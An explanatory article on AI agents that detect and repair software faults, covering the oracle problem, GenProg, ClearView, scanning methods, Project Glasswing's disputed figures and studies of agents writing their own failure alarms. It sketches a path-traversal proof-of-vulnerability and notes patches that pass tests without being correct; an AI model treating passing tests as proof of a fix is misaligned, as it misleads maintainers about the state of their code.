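# Automated bug detection and self-repair by AI agents

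## What an automated repair loop is and where it came from

Automated bug detection and self-repair is the use of software to find and fix faults in programs with little or no help from a programmer. Researchers have worked on it for more than two decades, at first with rules, statistics and search. Newer systems use language models, which are AI systems that produce text and code. These models act as agents, meaning that they work towards a goal by calling tools such as a code editor, a shell or a test runner.

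An automated repair loop has five steps. The agent first detects a problem, either by searching code for weaknesses or by monitoring a running system for unexpected behavior. It then diagnoses the cause, writes a fix, and checks that the fix works and has broken nothing else. Finally, it records the lesson, for instance as a new test, so that the same mistake is caught if it returns.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) divide the loop differently in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI in running online services. They count six stages: detection, triage, localisation, diagnosis, mitigation and learning. Triage groups alerts and assigns them to an owner. Mitigation restores the service, with or without new code. They also point out that a system can perform well at one stage and still produce output that is unsuitable for the next, so a good detection score is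 weak evidence of how well the whole loop works.

### An example, and the terms it needs

A web service might let users upload archives, such as ZIP files, and unpack each one into its own folder. The archive stores a name for each file inside it, and the service adds that name to the folder's path to decide where to write the file. In a file path, "../" means "go up one folder". If an archive contains a file named "../../config/settings", the service writes the file outside the intended folder, perhaps over its own configuration.

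This flaw, which security engineers call path traversal, is a realistic concern. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the vulnerability types in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for autonomous repair systems that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025.

The fault here is the missing check on the file name, and the failure is the wrong behaviour that results, when a file is written where it should not be. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues place an error between the two, meaning an incorrect state inside the system that may or may not reach the user. A fault that has not yet caused an error is dormant. The archive service could run for years with a dormant fault, because ordinary archives contain no file names that the check would reject. Monitoring would show nothing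 during those years, but a careful reading of the code could reveal the fault on the first day.

The root cause is the defect whose removal stops the failure and its variants, and it is often far from where the failure appears. For example, if the overwritten settings file makes the service crash at its next restart, the crash occurs in the code that reads settings, even though that code is correct. Zhao and colleagues, who write for people operating live systems, define the root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on. They describe a payment service whose new release keeps objects in a cache without limit. Memory fills up, payments slow down, and the checkout page retries its calls, which adds traffic and slows everything further. Returning to the previous release removes the cause, while a restart only helps until memory fills up again.

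A patch is a proposed change to code or configuration meant to fix a fault, and a pull request submits a patch to a project for review and merging. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A regression is behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. A patch that made the archive service refuse every file with a dot in its name would stop the attack but cause a regression for nearly every user.

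### The oracle problem

To call the first behaviour a failure and the second a regression, somebody has to know what the service ought to do. Whatever supplies that judgement is an oracle: a test, a specification or a person. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978 and give it a formal definition. An oracle D is a partial function that takes a record of what a tester did to a program and how the program responded, and returns true or false. They compare it with an imaginary oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. For any record a on which D gives a verdict:

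- D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), so that whatever D accepts really is correct.
- D is complete if G(a) implies D(a), so that D accepts everything correct.

An oracle cannot in general be both, and nobody knows G except for trivial programs.

For repair, the most important limit of tests is that they are partial, since they check only the inputs they contain. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, by Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, illustrates this with a short program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 0 and 55, the program prints the right answer, 55, and then loops forever. One way to pass a test on that input is to replace the whole program with two instructions that print the second number and stop. But given 1071 and 1029, the new program prints 1029, when the correct answer is 21. A second test on those numbers rules this patch out,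 and the search can then find the sensible repair, which adds one instruction to stop after printing. Nothing in the program itself distinguishes the good patch from the bad one, so the search depends on a test written by someone who knows what a greatest common divisor is.

A program's output can be checked only against a standard from outside the program, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. Barr and colleagues sort these standards, called oracles, by origin. Some come from a written specification, and others can be derived, for example from an earlier version of the program. Implicit oracles require no knowledge of the program's purpose because they detect behaviour that is almost always wrong, such as a crash. Where none of these is adequate, a person has to decide whether the output is correct.

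A crash detector would miss the archive service's bug, because writing a file to the wrong folder does not crash anything, at least not right away. Comparing the service with an earlier version would not help if that version has the same fault, as it probably does. A written rule that no file may land outside the target folder would catch the bug at once, but only if somebody thought to write the rule. Barr and colleagues observe that most testers in industry have neither formal specifications nor automated partial oracles. Of the 694 publications they collected from 1978 to 2012, 317 dealt with specified oracles and 56 with the situation where no automated oracle exists. A specification can also be wrong, and Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a service follows such a specification exactly.

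### Four levels of human involvement

Since people are the oracle of last resort, it matters how much of the loop they see. Four arrangements are possible:

1. The agent only reports what it has found, and people write the fixes.
2. The agent writes fixes, and a person approves every one.
3. The agent applies fixes on its own, and a person sees only exceptions, such as a patch that fails a check or touches a sensitive file.
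4. Nobody looks before the change is live.

The phrase "without routine human review" covers the last two.

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues use a similar scale, which ranks a system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. At the top level, people set the policy and review exceptions, while the system carries out reversible actions they approved in advance. Zhao and colleagues still call for a trial on a small part of the service first and a switch that stops the system. At every level, people review at least some of the system's work, though two of the systems in the history below ran without human review.

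### From autonomic computing to language-model agents

In October 2001 IBM warned that software was becoming too complex for even skilled staff to install, tune and maintain. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) set out IBM's answer, computing systems that manage themselves according to administrators' goals. Each component would have a manager that monitors it, analyses the readings, plans a response and executes it, drawing on shared knowledge. The paper gives the example of an upgrade to an accounting system. Minutes after five new modules are installed, automatic tests find wrong output in three of them, and the system returns to its old version. A diagnostic component then reads the log files, identifies which of the three modules is at fault and sends a ticket to a software developer.

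The system that Kephart and Chess imagined could match a diagnosis against existing patches, but it still had to alert a programmer when it found none. They expected people to hand over control in stages, to systems that would first collect information, then advise, then make minor decisions themselves. They also warned that self-managing systems would greatly magnify the consequences of any mistake people made in specifying the goals, which is the oracle problem at a larger scale.

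Weimer and colleagues supplied the missing step in 2009 with a method that became known as GenProg. It could write a patch that no programmer had written before. It takes a faulty program, at least one test that fails and several that pass, and then breeds variants of the program in the manner of biological evolution:

- A statement that runs only during the failing test gets a weight of 1, and one that also runs during a passing test gets a much smaller weight, such as 0.01. The weights steer changes towards the likely site of the fault.
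- A change deletes a statement, swaps it for another or inserts another after it. The method never invents a statement. It borrows from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably wrote it correctly in another.
- Variants that pass more tests have a better chance of surviving into the next round. The search ends when one passes them all, and a final stage strips out changes that turn out to be unnecessary.

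The method found patches for ten C programs totaling 63,000 lines, in under 200 seconds on average. In a larger trial, *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues) reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs at about $8 each. The search judged patches only by the tests, so "fixed" can mean only that the tests passed. The two-instruction divisor program shows that passing a few tests may be weak evidence that a program is correct.

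ClearView, which Perkins, Kim and colleagues describe in *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software*, patched running programs with no human intervention at any step. Unlike GenProg, it didn't need source code or a failing test. It observed normal runs of a Windows application and inferred rules that held in all of them, for instance about the values in a given memory location. When a monitor detected an attack, ClearView looked for rules that the attack had broken, generated patches that forced each rule to hold again, and applied them without a restart. It then observed the patched program and dropped any patch that caused crashes or didn't help.

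DARPA hired an outside team to attack the Firefox browser under ClearView's protection. ClearView blocked all ten of the team's exploits, and for seven of them it produced a patch that let the browser carry on working. The team could not find a legitimate input that the final patched browser handled wrongly, which is encouraging, though one team's search could have missed such an input. ClearView's monitors detected only writes beyond the bounds of allocated memory and illegal jumps in the flow of control, so they would have missed the archive attack. ClearView also corrected a fault's effects only in the running program, leaving the defect in the source code for the maintainers to find.

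ClearView also had to wait for an attack, whereas the machines in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge looked for faults themselves. In the final, in August 2016, seven machines competed for most of a day over software that nobody had analysed before, each trying to patch its own copy and exploit weaknesses in its rivals' copies. They had to find and patch flaws in seconds, a process that usually takes months, according to DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). Gizmodo reported that the rules forbade any manual input. Points depended partly on keeping the software working correctly, according to DARPA's programme page, *CGC*, so the machines' designers had a reason to avoid crude patches. The demonstration was striking but artificial, because the programs were custom-made and ran on a special operating system, and a bad patch lost a team points but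 harmed no customer.

Facebook brought automated repair to a large commercial codebase in 2018. Its paper *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* describes a tool, SapFix, that received crashes from an automated testing system and tried several remedies. It could undo the change that had introduced the crash, apply a template, or make small edits to the faulty statement. It then checked whether the patched program compiled, whether the crash persisted, and whether new crashes appeared. These checks rely on implicit oracles, and tests written by developers supplemented them. An engineer had to accept a patch that passed before SapFix could deploy it. The templates came from a companion tool, which Facebook's *Getafix* describes as learning from engineers' past fixes. This was an early form of the loop's last step, recording lessons.

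By this point each of the five steps existed in some system, but every system followed a sequence set by its designers. Zhao and colleagues consider the decisive change to be agents that choose what to examine next based on what they have just found. Such an agent can notice a delay, pull the records of individual requests, identify a recent release as a possible cause, inspect it, and stop to ask for help if the evidence remains unclear. Language models can also interpret material such as documentation and bug reports, which earlier tools could hardly use, and write code that is neither a template nor a copy of a nearby statement. DARPA's second competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, accordingly replaced custom-made programs with real open-source projects in C and Java. Companies have since built agents for the same work, including Google DeepMind's CodeMender.

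AI agents have gained abilities faster than permission to use them, at least in running online services. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems based on language models and judged each by what it did under evaluation. Fourteen advised a person who made every decision. Six could investigate on their own but not change anything. Only two could alter a live or test system, both within narrow limits, and neither came with a controlled comparison from production showing that it improved outcomes. The audit excludes general coding agents, which propose changes to source code and have a different record.

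## Finding faults with security scans, audits and compliance checks

An agent can search for faults while they are still dormant. Several methods for doing this are much older than language models, and agents now run the older tools as well as reading code themselves. Each method needs different input and misses different faults. The archive service described earlier, with its unchecked file names, is a useful test case for most of these methods.

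### Static analysis, fuzzing and dependency scanning

Static analysis checks source code against a set of rules without running it. Each warning gives a line number and the rule that triggered it. For many security rules, the analyser traces data through the program. It marks where outside data enters (sources), the operations that could do harm with it (sinks) and the checks that make it safe (sanitisers), then warns about any path from a source to a sink without a sanitiser. In the archive service, the source is the file name inside the archive and the sink is the instruction that opens a file for writing. There is no sanitiser between them, so a rule for path traversal would probably catch the fault.

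The method does worse when a check exists but is inadequate. A programmer might block "../" and forget that Windows also accepts "..\". An analyser that accepts this check as a sanitiser gives no warning. The mistake is realistic. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, lists on its disclosure dashboard a flaw in junrar, a library for unpacking RAR archives, in which backslashes in the path allowed files to be written anywhere. Static analysis also misses faults that no rule describes and raises false alarms about execution paths that can never occur. Better engineering can reduce these errors but not eliminate them, because Henry Rice's 1953 theorem implies that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it behaves in a given way.

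Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of mutated inputs to find ones that crash it. It needs a program that runs, a few sample inputs and a harness, a short piece of code that passes each input to the part under test. The fuzzer alters the samples, for instance by flipping bits or copying blocks, and keeps any variant that reaches code no earlier input had reached. Every report includes an input that crashes the program. Engineers often build the program with extra checks that stop it at the first invalid memory access, which might otherwise go unnoticed.

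Random changes to an input rarely get past some conditions. If a program continues only when four bytes of the input match a fixed value, a blind guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts, although modern fuzzers have ways around simple comparisons. Heavy testing can also miss a flaw that needs an unusual combination of values. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) cites Anthropic's example of a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that went undetected through more than five million automated test runs. The archive service's fault causes no crash, so to catch it an engineer would have to give the harness an oracle that raises an error whenever a file appears outside the target folder.

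A dependency scanner lists the outside libraries in a program, with their version numbers, and reports any that match databases of published flaws such as CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each flaw a number. If the archive service used junrar, the scanner would not flag the library until its first run after somebody published an advisory. Maintainers sometimes ship a fix without an advisory, as Anthropic notes, and the scanner then misses the flaw. It also misses code that a programmer has copied into the project by hand. Many of its false alarms concern flaws in library functions that the program never calls.

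### Audits by language models

A language model can audit code without a prepared list of patterns. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a scanner that reads source code, traces data and examines how components interact across files. The user selects a code repository, and the scanner explains each finding, including its likely impact and severity, how to reproduce it, and how confident the model is that it is real. Because a model can also interpret comments and documentation, it may notice when code breaks the rules they state, which a fixed pattern could hardly detect.

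The explanation can be fluent and wrong. An agent can therefore go on to build a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the fault and so shows that it is real. For the archive service, the work might go like this:

1. The agent reads the upload code and forms a hypothesis, namely that the service joins file names to the folder path without checking them.
2. It starts a copy of the service in an isolated environment.
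3. It builds an archive containing a file named "../../proof.txt" and uploads it as an ordinary user would.
4. It searches for proof.txt outside the target folder. If the file is there, the agent attaches the archive to its report. If not, it revises the hypothesis or drops it.

AI models went from finding under 20% of vulnerabilities on CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The detection rate does not measure false alarms, however. An audit can also miss a fault that depends on code in another repository or on the settings of a live system that the agent cannot see. Two audits of the same code may return different findings.

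### Compliance checks

A compliance check tests whether a system follows a written rule, which may come from a law, an industry standard or a company's own policy. It compares the system's current configuration with the rule and reports a pass or fail for each machine or account, with the evidence.

Suppose a policy forbids administrators to log in to servers remotely as "root", the all-powerful account on a Linux machine. The purpose is to make every action traceable to a person. Somebody who wants to turn the rule into a test has several decisions to make:

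- "Servers" must become something a program can list, such as every machine in the company's inventory.
- The rule must correspond to a setting. On most Linux servers this is PermitRootLogin, which belongs to the remote-login program OpenSSH.
- The test should ask OpenSSH for the value in force, because reading one configuration file could miss another that overrides it.
- Only the value "no" may pass. When the setting is absent, OpenSSH by default still lets root log in with a cryptographic key.

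The finished test checks that `PermitRootLogin` is set to `no` on every server in the inventory. An agent can write such a test, run it on thousands of machines and submit a pull request for each failure.

A company can pass the test and still defeat the rule's purpose. If ten administrators share an account named "ops" that has the same powers as root, the logs will not show which of them did what, yet every server passes. A server missing from the inventory is never tested. In Barr and colleagues' terms for oracles, the test is unsound because it accepts some incorrect systems. Adding conditions helps, but each one covers only a workaround that somebody has already thought of.

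Other rules are very hard to test automatically. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires "appropriate" security measures, and what counts as appropriate depends on the risk, the cost and the state of the art. A policy may limit access to people who need it for their jobs. A program can list who has access and when they last used it, but a doctor who has not opened a patient's file for a year may still need it tomorrow. A program can also confirm that someone signed a form saying they had reviewed the logs, but not whether they read them.

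A language model can check more than a fixed test can in a compliance audit. For example, it could compare access lists with job descriptions and ask a manager about mismatches. But its verdict would depend on how it interprets a rule, and there would be no crash or misplaced file to settle a dispute. The large published results for agents from Anthropic and OpenAI concern security flaws in code, so they are weak evidence of how well an agent would audit compliance.

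### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false reports, because flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 20 are flawed, and a scanner catches 90% of the flawed ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the sound ones. It reports 18 real flaws and about 100 false ones, so only about 15% of its reports are correct.

The general formula, where *p* is the share of functions with a flaw, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false alarms among sound functions, is:

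share of reports that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A scanner that caught all 20 flaws would raise the share of reports that are real only from 15% to 17%, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of sound functions would raise it to 64%. Once programmers have fixed the 18 flaws, two remain, and a second scan with the same error rates would return about two real reports and 100 false ones. A loop that scans the same code repeatedly therefore needs to keep a record of the alarms people have already rejected.

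Requiring a proof of vulnerability can raise the share of reports that are real, because it adds a further test based on what the program does when it runs. Suppose, using invented rates, that an agent can build a working proof for 80% of the real flaws but only 1% of the false reports. About 14 of the 18 real flaws and one false report would survive, so about 94% of the reports that reach a person would be real. The other four real flaws would lack a proof, perhaps because they need special hardware or rare timing. A sensible system would therefore keep unproven reports in a separate, lower-priority list rather than treat them as disproved.

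A proof of concept shows that an input causes a certain behaviour, but not that the behaviour matters. The agent may have called an internal function directly with values that no attacker could supply. The maintainers may also regard the behaviour as intended, or as outside what they promise the software will protect against. A false report can therefore include a working proof of concept, so somebody who knows the project has to decide whether the report is valid.

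### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to look for flaws in their own software. Within a month they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join.

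Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and has published much more about that work. A model first identifies possible problems. Six outside security firms then take a share of these, reproduce each one, judge whether it is real and how severe it is, and write a report for the maintainers. Other findings go directly to maintainers without this independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for all findings.

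A public ledger lists findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Until the disclosure period for a finding ends, its entry contains little more than a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. Once the details are published, anyone can check that they match the hash, but until then nobody can tell from the hash whether the flaw is real. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been counting the entries.

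The table combines his counts with Anthropic's own. The May figures for reports and patches come from Coopersmith (2026), who copied them to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The September column comes from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and the November ledger counts come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

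| | 22 May 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Entries in the public ledger | – | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Ledger entries marked fixed | – | 202 | 217 |
| Ledger entries withdrawn | – | 245 | 419 |
| Ledger entries marked duplicate | – | 2 | 1,654 |

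#### How many of the findings are real

By 2 November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). In May, reviewers had confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 candidates that the model rated high or critical, but agreed with that severity rating for only 62.4% of the 1,752. Both confirmation rates are high for any scanner and far above the 15% in the base-rate example.

The firms have reviewed about a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes those of high and critical severity, so the rate may not hold for the rest. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings (real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to repair). It excludes the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, which make up 63% of everything reported. Anthropic notes that these may include false positives.

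Results were much worse for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of the 34 whose status VulnCheck gives, the project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet decided on nine. So 24% of the 25 settled reports were real vulnerabilities.

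Part of the gap may come from the lack of human review. VulnCheck connects the curl reports with OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic opened in October that sends enrolled projects reports straight from the model (Anthropic, *OSS Scanner*, 2026). The base rate could also contribute, since a smaller share of a scanner's finds will be real in code that others have already searched thoroughly. A maintainer may also apply a stricter definition of a vulnerability than a hired firm does. One project is not enough to decide between these explanations, but it shows that readers should not expect 94% to hold everywhere.

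Claude's severity ratings also matched those of the outside firms more closely than those of the maintainers. Claude and the firms gave the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. But when Garrity compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers', Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic says this is because maintainers apply project-specific rules that the model does not have when it rates a finding. The maintainers' rating usually matters most when a team is deciding what to fix first.

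#### How many have been fixed

In Garrity's September count, 2,736 of 26,153 findings had reached the ledger, which marked 202 as fixed. In November he wrote that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. He doubted the high confirmation rate because the ledger held more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones.

The ledger is a poor measure of repairs, though. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches in September and 629 in November, a rise of 208, while the ledger gained 15. Garrity noticed the mismatch in September and suspected that the ledger was "AI-assisted and under-reviewed". Another possible explanation is that entries stay marked "disclosed" until Anthropic can reveal the details, so recent fixes are not yet shown as fixed. Anthropic has not publicly reconciled the two numbers, so the criticism is fair even if the lower number is misleading.

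The withdrawn and duplicate entries are also easy to misread. Anthropic withdraws an entry when it retracts a finding, but also when the bug was already known or when an edit to the details creates a new entry, so the 419 withdrawals can't be counted as 419 false positives. Anthropic defines a ledger duplicate as the same bug as another of its own findings, although Garrity took the 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same bugs first. More than a fifth of the ledger consisted of repeats, some of which maintainers had already received, and the headline total of 37,966 candidates probably contains many more.

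The patched share also depends on the denominator. The 629 patches are 1.7% of all candidates but 12% of the findings reported to maintainers, who cannot fix bugs they have not been told about. The patched share of reported findings was 6% in May. Poireault puts the fixed share at under 0.5% of all findings, using the ledger's count of 217, but 217 of 37,966 is nearly 0.6%. He also describes 5,276 ledger entries as validated, although no outside firm had reviewed some of them.

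The security expert Bruce Schneier had raised the same issue in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He accepted that the project was finding many vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous, but complained that almost none had a patch. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. He also rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

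In its May update, Anthropic had already given three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers get before details become public. This delay exists because publishing the details of an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Finally, maintainers had more reports than they could handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

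The argument about the 90 days was reasonable in May but is weaker now, because the period for everything reported by 22 May ended in August. Even if all 629 patches counted in November were for those 1,596 early reports, which is very unlikely, about 60% of the reports would still have no known patch. Undercounting could explain some of the remainder, but overload seems the more important cause. The contrast with companies that repair their own code supports this. Customers of Claude Security, who did not need to coordinate with volunteers elsewhere, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, according to the same update.

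Anthropic's own assessment became more sober in October, when it announced a wider security programme and wrote that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently (Anthropic, 2026). It had reviewed about 6,000 of over 29,000 candidates, and it named human validation as the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also cuts the default time maintainers have before details become public, from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws reported from January 2027, and to 45 for others. The policy allows extensions, and shorter deadlines may well speed up repairs. But if a project still cannot keep up, attackers could learn of a flaw before its users have a fix.

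### From Aardvark to Codex Security

OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* presented an agent in October 2025, built on GPT-5, that finds vulnerabilities, validates them and helps to fix them. In March 2026 the company renamed the agent Codex Security and built it into Codex, its coding tool. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* that OpenAI made the command-line program open source in July but kept access to the scanner itself restricted.

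OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November, describes a separate research pipeline that the company ran on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Scout and analyst agents search for flaws, and later stages validate each one, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a patch. In one run, the pipeline validated and wrote patches for 948 local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone with limited access to a machine gain full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million in model usage, or about $1,270 per flaw.

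OpenAI's count of 948 flaws is not comparable with Anthropic's 37,966, because Anthropic counts every candidate before anyone has checked it, while OpenAI counts only flaws that have passed validation and have a proposed patch. However, OpenAI's own pipeline does the validation, so the 948 is better evidence of how easily agents can now produce a finished report than of how often maintainers agree with it. OpenAI does report that kernel maintainers are moving quickly to patch the flaws.

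## Noticing failures while the software runs

Scans before release miss some faults, and others do no harm until something around the program changes, such as the format of a supplier's data. The running system therefore has to raise an alarm that brings in an engineer or a repair agent. The alarm may miss a real failure, or it may go off when nothing needs fixing. Making it more sensitive usually reduces missed failures but increases needless alarms.

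### Error rates and thresholds

The simplest alarms count errors. Suppose the owners of the archive service promise that 99.9% of uploads will succeed over 30 days. Engineers call this promise a service level objective (SLO), and the error budget is the 0.1% of uploads that are allowed to fail. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* compares several ways to turn an SLO into an alarm.

One rule could raise an alarm whenever at least 0.1% of requests had failed in the past ten minutes. It would detect a total outage in 0.6 seconds. But ten minutes of errors at that rate use only 0.02% of the month's error budget, so an engineer could get 144 alarms a day, ignore them all and still meet the target. A stricter rule might wait until errors over the past hour reach 36 times the permitted rate, which would use 5% of the budget. That rule would raise few needless alarms, but errors at 35 times the permitted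 rate could use up the whole budget in 20.5 hours without setting it off.

Google recommends calling an engineer immediately if errors use 2% of the monthly error budget in an hour or 5% in six hours, and opening a ticket for the next working day if they use 10% in three days. These rules work less well for a small service. With ten requests an hour, a single failed request uses 13.9% of the monthly budget. Engineers can add artificial requests to get a steadier signal, but these hide a failure if they succeed while real requests fail.

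Needless alerts can also lead people to miss failures, because they stop reading alerts carefully. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* describes how the team running Bigtable, a storage system, spent so much time sorting through alerts that it often missed the few problems affecting users. The team temporarily lowered its performance target and turned off email alerts, which gave it time to fix the underlying problems.

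Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *AlertGuardian*, studied more than 200 systems at a large internet company and found that over 70% of them produced at least 200 alerts a minute on average. Some produced tens of thousands a day without any failure. Common causes were over-sensitive fixed thresholds and routine events such as nightly restarts. The researchers built a filter that removed about 95% of alerts, though readers can't tell from that figure alone how many of those were useful warnings. They also had language models rewrite alert rules, and engineers accepted 375 of the 1,174 revisions. In one large security operation, only about 0.01% of daily alerts related to real attacks, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

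Serious failures still get past automated monitoring. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) reviewed 156 severe incidents in Microsoft's services for running AI models and found that monitoring detected about 74% of them. Reasons for late detection included low traffic, badly configured alerts and missing data.

### Unusual behaviour and wrong answers

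Engineers can let a monitor learn what is normal instead of choosing a threshold, so they don't have to predict what will break. The monitor might record how many uploads arrive each hour and how much memory the service uses, then raise an alarm when either leaves its usual range. But unusual behaviour is not always harmful, and a successful advertising campaign could set off the same alarm as an attack. Google generally avoids monitors that learn their own thresholds, except for simple rules that detect unexpected changes in user traffic.

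A service can also produce wrong results while every measurement looks normal. The archive service, for example, would count an upload as successful even if a file landed in the wrong folder. An end-to-end test can catch this by using the service as a customer would and checking the result. Similarly, an agent can finish building software without hitting an error and still leave bugs in it, as Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent System Operations*.

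Failures of this kind can last a long time. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 of them over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the agent's output caught about 70% of them. In one case, an error message ended up in the notes that a language model was summarising. The model treated it as news and sent the user an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models.)

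Wu also found 67 checks that had run empty code for months and therefore always passed. Wu discovered them only when he or she deliberately broke the system to test a new check and no alarm went off. Wu studied a single system and selected failures that its automated checks had missed, so the results do not show how often such checks work.

Language models can help by writing more checks. In *FlyCatcher*, Souza, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a model turn existing tests into checkers that run alongside the live program. For example, a test might add one item to a list and confirm that the length is one. The checker keeps its own count of additions and deletions, and compares the list's length with that count after every change. From 400 tests, the method produced 300 checkers that stayed correct when the researchers ran the programs' full test suites.

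The researchers then planted small faults in one of the programs. The checkers caught 26 of the 1,822 that the original tests had missed. That rate of 1.4% probably understates their value, because 18 of 30 undetected changes the researchers inspected did not affect the program's behavior. False alarms were very rare. However, in five-minute runs of two programs under a realistic workload, only 44% and 37% of the checkers ever ran.

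### Alarms that agents write for their own programs

An agent that writes a program seems well placed to write its alarms too, since it should know what the program depends on. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested this. Their agents wrote programs and improved them over repeated trials. The finished programs then ran with no model watching, so only an alarm could bring the agent back. There were five kinds of task:

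- Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers.
- Kangaroo, an arcade game of climbing between platforms.
- Craftax, an open-ended survival game.
- Service autoscaling, which means adding and removing servers so that a simulated online service meets its hourly targets.
- AppWorld, a set of simulated apps from which the program compiles a daily report.

The agents had instructions to write down each condition the program's rules relied on, with a check that ran at every step. A check could confirm the condition, contradict it or be inconclusive. An alarm went off once there were at least three contradictions and they outnumbered the confirmations. In AppWorld, one contradiction was enough. The improvement process kept a new version only if it did the task better, so nothing rewarded an agent for writing checks that worked.

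The researchers then changed the environment. Separate AI sessions that had not seen the programs wrote most of the changes, and the researchers kept only changes that left the task possible. If J⁰ is a program's average score in the original environment and J⁻ its average after the change, the program failed when:

J⁻ < ½ J⁰

Each program ran ten times under each change. An alarm system counted as missing a failure if it went off in fewer than half of those runs.

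For comparison, the researchers tried two alarms from outside the program. The outcome rule went off when a run's success count fell below half the program's usual average. The general monitor learned normal ranges for many statistics from 20 ordinary runs and went off when a program went outside them. The table gives results for programs written by OpenAI's Codex. "Needless" is the share of changes that set off the alarm even though the program coped with them.

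| Task | Failures | Own checks: missed | Own checks: needless | Outcome rule: missed | Outcome rule: needless | General monitor: missed | General monitor: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 23% | 7% | 11% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 8% | 9% | 0% | 18% | 58% |
| Service autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 13% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | 0% | – | – | 61% | 40% |
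| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 32% | 25% | 7% | 0% | 100% |

In the first three tasks, the agents' own checks missed far more failures than the outcome rule and raised more false alarms. The outcome rule had an advantage because it closely resembles the definition of failure, but its success shows that the programs had the information they needed to detect failures. AppWorld is harder because a program there cannot check whether its report is correct, which is an instance of the oracle problem.

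The general monitor caught most failures in those three tasks, but it reacted to harmless changes almost as readily as to harmful ones. In Craftax it raised an alarm on 68% of days when nothing had changed, which made it useless there. It had other advantages over the agents' checks, since it could learn from 20 normal runs and the researchers had developed it on Seaquest.

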